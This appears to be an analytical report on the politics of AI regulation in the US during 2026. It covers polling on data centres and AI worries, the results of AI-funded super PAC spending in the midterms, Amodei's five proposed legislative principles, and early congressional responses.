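Data centres mattered more than AI safety did. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most important one. This doesn't conflict with the AP's result, because people can call any number of issues a major factor. Large majorities opposed having a data centre in their own community. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters also rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

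It is harder to say how many votes opposition to data centres changed. CBS News argues that this opposition helped Democrats, because most opponents voted Democratic, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, also credits anger about data centres with helping Democrats win. But most Republicans opposed a local data centre too, and still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Democrats were already more likely to oppose data centres, so opponents would have been more likely to vote Democratic even if the issue had changed nobody's mind.

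A vote against a data centre also doesn't show support for testing frontier models. When Navigator asked about data centres in December 2025, the biggest worry in every party was that they would use too much energy and raise local electricity bills. At that time, 36% favoured a local data centre, 32% opposed one and 32% were unsure. Far more people wanted data centres built under rules that protected consumers and the environment than wanted construction slowed or stopped. By early October 2026, 56% of registered voters in the Reuters/Ipsos poll supported limits on building data centres, including 69% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans.

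Concern about jobs was more common than concern about loss of control. In the same poll, 84% saw AI as a threat to American workers, according to International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026). Fewer saw foreign competition for jobs (74%), large companies (73%) or illegal immigration (60%) as a threat. The gap between the two AI concerns was smaller in AP-NORC's findings. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and a similar share said the same of protecting workers, according to Ortutay and Sanders' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

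When Navigator asked people for their top two concerns about AI, 44% chose safety and security, ahead of the economy and society at 35% each. The safety option covered cyberattacks, scams and dangerous weapons as well as AI threatening humanity, so the 44% figure doesn't show how many people were worried about extinction.

Neither party had clearly won the public's trust on AI. Rasmussen Reports found a significant advantage for Democrats, but in AP-NORC's poll 23% trusted Democrats more, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

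### What the AI money bought

Two networks of political committees fought over AI policy. Leading the Future, the industry's network, wanted light rules, while Public First, which had significant backing from Anthropic, wanted stronger safeguards. Together with other AI committees, they spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a count by the writer Molly White that Stan cites.

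A larger figure, $250 million, includes committees funded by the cryptocurrency industry. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side these committees backed had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. The committees had spent $74.7 million on the losing side in those races, and most of this was probably crypto money. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts crypto's total at $170 million, and the main crypto network spent $58.6 million in three competitive general-election races that it lost. The poor results are therefore weaker evidence about AI policy than the combined total suggests.

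Only a few contests directly tested the influence of AI money. The most expensive was June's Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future, the industry committee, spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, a sponsor of the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher. The industry committee's target lost even though the committee was outspent, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters did not choose an opponent of regulation. The primary took place three months before the September warnings.

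In the general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. Its largest spending in a competitive race was the $4.8 million that two linked committees spent backing Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". That attack was about data centres, so it is not evidence that voters were judging Graham's views on frontier AI.

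Fortune's tally of the closest races, which Stan also cites, undermines Public First's claim that the results were "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Most of the Republicans that either network supported lost. If voters had been punishing opposition to AI safeguards, Republicans with Public First's support should have done better than the rest. A national swing against Trump's party would produce the same losses among both networks' Republicans.

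The money may still matter less in future because it failed to impress. White argues that crypto committees' influence in Congress depends largely on lawmakers' fear of them, and the same probably applies to AI committees. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that AI committees changed tactics before the election because of a backlash in both parties. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, although his company's president was among the largest donors. Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million left, a fifth of what it had started with.

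### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November, with a Democratic Congress due to convene in January, Amodei published a second essay. In September he had asked for a slower pace without explaining how a law would impose one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed that legislation on frontier AI should rest on five principles:

1. risk assessment requirements
2. testing and auditing
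3. embedded evaluators
4. speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models faster and faster
5. pacing the frontier of AI

The first two resemble California's SB 53 and Amodei's June proposal, and the third comes from the September essay. The fourth, limits on self-improvement, is the main addition. In September he had mentioned such limits only as the most difficult kind of international agreement, but now he wanted them in American law.

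The speed limit is a waiting period between finishing a new frontier model and using it to help build the next one. According to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), Amodei proposed a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic voluntarily adopted one of 14 days. Suppose a company finishes a model every 90 days and each model starts work on its successor at once. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most 16%, to 104 days, while a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen it to at most 150 to 180 days. The real delay would be shorter, because staff and older models could keep working during the wait.

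Anthropic also postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks. This partly meets David Sacks's September challenge to slow down immediately. But six weeks is much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped for, and Anthropic's own waiting period is less than a quarter of the shortest one he wanted for everyone.

The financial cost of the delay also looks modest. Anthropic was publicly traded by then, and Parekh, citing Reuters, notes that its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Investors evidently did not treat the delay as a serious loss, though shares can rise for many reasons in one morning.

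Amodei defended the decision to keep building AI by citing what he calls a "Race to the Top". When a company adopts a good safety practice, he argues, it attracts staff and customers, and rivals copy the practice to compete. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice influenced them. He admits that this works best for a leading company and that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field. His argument also suits Anthropic's commercial interests, because it gives the company a reason to stay in the lead whether or not Congress acts. He rejected a pause as neither feasible nor desirable, but said elsewhere that he would accept a verifiable one if it were "truly global" and included China, which he thought unlikely.

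The proposals had "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), an article in the conservative magazine *National Review*. Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican congressman from Kentucky, objected that technology executives write the laws that govern them and fund the politicians who pass them. "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," he wrote. Anthropic had proposed legislation and backed a political network, but the network supported stronger safeguards, which would bind Anthropic too.

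Nuala O'Connor, an expert on technology governance, said in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) that she was unsure whether the federal government had any legal mechanism for ordering an industry-wide slowdown or pause. She thought more targeted restraints, such as product liability and stricter export controls, were more likely. If she is right, the last two of Amodei's principles will be harder to turn into law than the first three.

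### Attention in Congress, but no new law

By early December, the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and the Republican Nathaniel Moran were preparing for the new Congress by setting up a House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. It would be the first congressional caucus to focus on the safety and security risks of advanced AI. A caucus is an informal group of members that can build support for a bill but cannot send one to the floor for a vote.

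Whitesides said Americans were rightly concerned about where AI was heading, and rejected the choice between doing nothing and banning it. In his statement, as Newsweek quotes it, he mentions public concern and the speed of AI progress, but not Amodei or any other company head. Moran was also working on AI safety before the election, as a sponsor of the House "kill switch" bill.

Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, proposed something more powerful, a committee of both parties and both chambers modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of 1946. The 1946 committee oversaw nuclear technology and, unusually for a joint committee, could send bills to the House and Senate. Slotkin compared AI to nuclear power, which she described as a dangerous new technology that the country had managed to limit.

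Sanders went further by declaring a national emergency over AI, though a senator's declaration has no legal force, and asking Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. He had wanted a pause since before the September essay. He told CNN that AI had become a major campaign issue across the country and that senators were beginning to wake up to it.

The White House acted mainly on terminology and diplomacy. On the day of the September accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). Amodei's November essay praised the administration for steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline is a small move towards the international coordination Amodei had asked for, although Trump had rejected any global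 regulation. The administration was also considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

| Date (2026) | Event | What kind of action it was |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | Voluntary promise |
| 29 September | Trump renames AI within federal agencies | Executive order with no safety duties for developers |
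| 3 November | Voters reject data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures | Direct votes on data centres, not on the safety of AI models |
| 3 November | Democrats win the House and Senate | Change in who controls the policy agenda from January |
| 30 November | Amodei publishes five principles for legislation | Proposal from a company head |
| By early December | Sanders calls for a pause and a ban on superintelligence | Proposal from a senator |
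| By early December | Slotkin calls for a joint committee on AI safety | Proposal from a senator |
| By early December | Three House members move to launch a safety caucus | Organised attention |
| By early December | No federal law on frontier AI safety | Nothing enacted |

The bills in committee, on subjects including copyright and kill switches, have little time left. Any that fail to pass before the new Congress convenes in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Democrats will then choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get hearings. They will still need Republican votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, and two-thirds majorities in both chambers to override a veto from Trump.
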